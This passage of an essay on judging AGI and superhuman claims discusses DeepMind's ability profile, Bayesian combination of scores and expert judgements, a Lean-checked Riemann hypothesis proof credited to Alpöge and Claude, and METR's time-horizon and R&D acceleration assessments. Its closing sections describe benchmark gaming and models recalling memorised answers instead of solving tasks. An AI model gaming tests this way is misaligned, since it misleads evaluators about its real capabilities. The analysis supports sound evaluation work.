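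| Combined | Problem solving, social cognition |

Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each ability, using private questions and varied formats, and an outside party checks the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks to the representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats on each ability and publish the ten results as a profile with margins of error.

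*A Definition of AGI* also scores ten abilities, but it adds the scores into one total, which can hide a serious weakness. A profile that shows each score separately makes such a weakness much easier to see.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many real settings. Few people would meet this standard, even though it only requires being above the median on each ability. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but still small.

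The framework can't yet produce a complete profile because many of the tests don't exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) name half of the framework's abilities as the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five. Researchers also haven't yet shown how a low score on each ability affects practical work, so a company can't use the profile in place of a trial on the actual job.

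A human scale also leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of sensing distance with laser pulses and generating images directly. They expect to revise their list of abilities as systems develop new ones that don't fit it. They left speed off the list, partly because it depends on hardware, but they recommend measuring it alongside every ability.

The framework is also designed to measure a system's results without considering how it gets them. Testers can therefore apply it to any kind of system, including closed commercial models, but even scoring higher than 99% of people on all ten abilities can't show whether a system achieves more with fewer resources.

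## Combining scores and judgements in one verdict

A verdict about emergence or superhuman performance needs both scores and judgements based on reading the system's work. The two can disagree, and their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

We can describe each piece of evidence by a ratio R, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the pieces are independent,

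odds after = odds before × R(score) × R(judgement).

Suppose we start with even odds that a model has some ability. It then gets a test result that is four times as likely if it has the ability as if it doesn't, which raises the probability to 80%. If an expert reads its work and gives a favourable opinion that is three times as likely if it has the ability, the odds become 12 to 1, or 92%. If the expert instead finds signs of recalled text, which are three times as likely if the model lacks the ability, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. If the expert knew the score and went along with it, the opinion adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. Nobody can measure these ratios exactly, but the calculation shows why experts should read the work before they see the scores.

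When scores and judgements conflict, they may be about different claims. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index but not on its office tasks. If the scores and judgements are about the same claim, the next step is to look for a fault in either, such as leaked answers or a vague rubric. If neither has a fault, the verdict should be a narrower claim that both support, or be withheld for now.

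### What each claim needs

The table assumes that the claimant has already named the system, the ability and the comparison, and that independent raters agree reasonably well.

| Claim | Score evidence | Qualitative evidence | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new ability | Larger models succeed where smaller ones fail, under several scoring rules and in most training runs | Readers of the work find that the model did the task itself and didn't recall the answer or exploit the marking | Smaller models succeed with the same prompts and tools |
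| A superhuman result | The system beats a named group of people under comparable conditions, by more than the margin of error | Experts who don't know the source prefer the system's work, and a full record shows how much people helped | The same people do as well when they get the same time and tools |
| Emergent intelligence | The system learns new tasks in many fields cheaply, and experience with one saves effort on another | The same few concepts turn up in solutions to different problems, and altering them inside the model changes the answers to all of them | The system needs a separate routine for each field, or a small change of rule makes it start again from nothing |

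A claim that a system is superhuman in general would need the second row once for each ability, as in Google DeepMind's ten-part profile.

### What the computer check settles about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found jointly with Claude. The release had no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

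*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions about computer-checked proofs. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs?

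The proof passed all four checks, so it is correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1.48 million declarations behind those theorems. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) adds that people read the definitions and confirmed that they state the classical hypothesis.

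The check can't settle how much Alpöge contributed, because it would have come out the same whoever had found the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he had ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." An older proof of a related result relied on how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

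This is one participant's recollection, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude. But Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument, and it is hard to see how someone could have supplied those parts without understanding them, so Claude's share must have been large. Choosing the direction may still have been the step that Claude couldn't have taken alone. Torres mentions that Konstantin Kakaes, in *Quanta Magazine*, contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. When a result comes from a single prompt, anyone who reads the prompt can see what the person contributed.

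For the Riemann proof, researchers would need the full transcripts and some new runs. They could give some fresh copies of the model only the problem statement, others the statement and the toy setting, and others all of Alpöge's guidance, and see how far each copy gets. The model would need to have finished training before 20 November, since later models may have seen the proof.

No mathematician had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, so the proof by Alpöge and Claude is a superhuman result for the pair, but the same claim for Claude alone remains open. The evidence for a new ability is also incomplete. The proof did surprise people. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July, although many of them rarely update their forecasts. But calling the ability emergent in the 2022 sense would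 also require smaller models to fail with the same guidance.

### Why the length of a proof is a poor measure of its idea

Seventeen million lines look like the opposite of "more with less". But the same proof now exists at very different lengths:

| Version | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prose that Alpöge drafted with Claude and didn't publish | Over 250,000 pages | – |
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Nothing |
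| Readable Lean edition, 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Compact Lean edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's draft guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of thirteen hypotheses, and the generalized version |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to rewrite the original Lean proof into two shorter editions that prove the same five theorems. The compact edition is about 220 times shorter than the original, but the idea behind the proof is very unlikely to have become that much simpler in five days. Even the two new editions differ in length by a factor of four, mostly because one is meant for people to read.

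The length of a formal proof is roughly

new ideas + background that the library lacks + routine steps + code that software generates.

Only the first part concerns conceptual economy, and it can be tiny. In August, Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved in the 1990s. The Lean proof took 13 million lines, about 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate, according to Anthropic's technical account. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who holds a grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation.

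A finished proof also gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible proof. The original showed that the Riemann hypothesis can be proved in Lean in at most 17 million lines, and the compact edition lowered that limit to 76,000. Nobody knows how much shorter a proof could be.

Short results can be just as hard to understand. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that turn one point into another using polynomials. If such a map has a Jacobian determinant (a measure of how it stretches space) that is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture said that another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with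 work leading to the map. Baez (2026) gives it in full:

F(x, y, z) = ( y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³,
3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y,
2x − x³z − 3x²y ).

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). F therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to all three.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the map is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A polynomial of this degree in three variables can have 120 terms. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁷ candidates for each of the three components. This makes blind search a poor explanation, but Fable could still have either followed a general idea or made many educated guesses. Zepeda-Rodriguez,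 Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, later found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the map, but they couldn't explain the coefficients.

A better test of conceptual economy would be how much of the proof an expert can reconstruct from a short statement of the idea. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reduces the proof to one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from that estimate. If number theorists who knew only the idea for the estimate could work out most of the rest, the idea would be compact for them, however long the Lean code is. A second test is whether the idea works elsewhere. The same method proves the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, which is some evidence of breadth, but these results all lie within one part of number theory.

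A compact proof may still come from a wasteful search. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed on a related problem in August and used 60 copies of itself to check its work. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence of capability, but whether they show emergent intelligence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense therefore remains open.

### How expert judgements changed during 2026

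Experts' descriptions of AI mathematics seem to have changed quickly:

| Month | Who | What the judgement was about | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Greg Burnham of Epoch AI | All AI mathematics so far, as mathematicians had described it | Only ideas of a kind that people regularly have |
| August | The number theorist James Maynard | That month's methods for a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis | They offer no route to the hypothesis itself |
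| October | The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz | OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | It invents a completely new construction |

Burnham's reading comes from Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Maynard's comment from Scientific American, and Moshkovitz's from Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) describes a three-hour lecture in which Moshkovitz explained where earlier attempts got stuck and how a new tree-based code that the AI discovered gets around the obstacle.

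The judgements in the table are about different things, so they don't establish a trend from ordinary ideas to original ones. Burnham summarised other people's impressions of many results, while Moshkovitz studied one proof in detail. A completely new construction can also be of a kind that people regularly invent. Maynard's comment was only about the methods of that month, so the November proof, which took another route, doesn't contradict it.

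Judgements are comparable only if every judge answers the same question on the same scale. "How likely is it that a specialist who worked on this problem for a year would have had this idea?" is a better question than "Is this creative?", which is too vague. The answers should be fixed ranges, such as under 1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and over 50%. The record of each judgement should include the date, the judge's experience with the problem, any tie to the developer, and whether the judge read the proof or only a summary.

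The judges should rate several older results in the same sitting, including some that people found without AI. If their ratings of the older results have also risen since the last round, the judges have changed, not the models. Asking the judges again a year later would also help, because an idea often looks more obvious once people have simplified it.

### Time horizons and METR's tests of AI research

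The evaluation group METR faced a conflict between scores and judgements when it examined how far AI is speeding up AI research. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model would succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is

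probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any eight-hour job. Nor is it the time that the model takes, which is usually much shorter.

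The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

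By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported an updated set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and said that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, and METR often has to estimate how long these would take humans because having people do them would take so long. Tasks that test the skills most important to research also tend to lack answers that software can check.

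Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added open-ended tasks that its staff had to judge. Progress on some capabilities continued along an exponential trend. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Together, the scores and judgements support the narrower claim that models are improving fast at tasks with clear success criteria and remain weaker at tasks that need judgement.

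*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger conflict. It compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. Real work is messier and depends on knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and METR warns that its horizons don't carry over to such work. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against using horizons to predict when AI will take over whole jobs, but not against the trend on METR's own tasks.

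### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Earlier in November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, and its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI.

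The main trend came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

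A trend can't show what caused it, so METR relied on judgement and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, that implies it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR had good reason to look beyond staff opinion. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and METR's own research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

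Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have read the evidence differently.

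The withheld data could change the verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its pace. Scores from unreleased models count against this reading. But the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Outsiders can't test either reading against the internal data.

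METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. A second evaluator with the same access would help more. Until there is one, an outsider's confidence in the 80% figure has to rest mainly on trust in METR.

### Moving the standard after each success

One objection to qualitative criteria is that judges can change them whenever a machine succeeds. In August, AI mathematics seemed to contain only ideas that people regularly have. An AI then produced a completely new construction, and a month later the Riemann hypothesis was settled. A sceptic can now ask for a proof without expert guidance, or for one that people can understand. Judges who choose the requirement after seeing the result can reject any result. Enthusiasts can likewise announce after each success that this was the test that mattered. Judgements of emergent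 intelligence are especially vulnerable to shifting criteria because nobody has agreed how compact or broad a concept has to be.

Judges can answer the objection by registering their criteria in advance. Buzzard, for example, posted the four questions before anyone outside a small circle knew about the proof, and checkers could answer each one. The Riemann hypothesis was also such a criterion. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that for three decades people had named it as the obvious early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Because people chose this problem beforehand, its proof is much harder to dismiss as a case of AI solving a famous problem that happened to be easy for it, which one could suspect of AI's results before November.

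Yet "prove the Riemann hypothesis" is an incomplete criterion, because it doesn't specify how much human help is allowed or what a proof would show about the system. People can therefore agree that a system has passed the test and still disagree about what that implies about it.

Judges sometimes have good reason to revise a criterion. Many people once expected that only an intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue did it mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a criterion. Judges who revise a criterion should first report the verdict under the old one, then explain what they learned and apply the new one to people and earlier systems too. A new standard for mathematics, for example, is probably too strict if most mathematicians would fail it.

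### When a fixed test becomes a target

Fixing the criteria lets developers train for a test they know about. Epoch AI uses the word "benchmaxxing" for developers who put high scores ahead of the capabilities the scores are meant to measure. Developers can also train for a test without intending to cheat. *How to game the METR plot* argues that many of METR's tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas in which companies were already training their models for commercial reasons. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one more would raise the success rate there by 7 percentage points and noticeably lengthen the time horizon.

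Replacing a test's tasks makes it harder to train for but also shifts the results, as with the Intelligence Index. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of the models had changed. Testers should run some older models on every new set of tasks so that readers can tell a change in the test from a change in the models.

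It is safer to register the question, the scoring rule and the method for choosing tasks, and to keep the tasks themselves private or write new ones each time. Unsolved problems are useful because there is no existing answer for a model to memorise. Epoch AI chose the problems in its FrontierMath: Open Problems collection partly because they had a reasonable chance of needing new ideas, so any solution is worth reading closely. Each problem can be used only once, though, because a published solution soon becomes training data.
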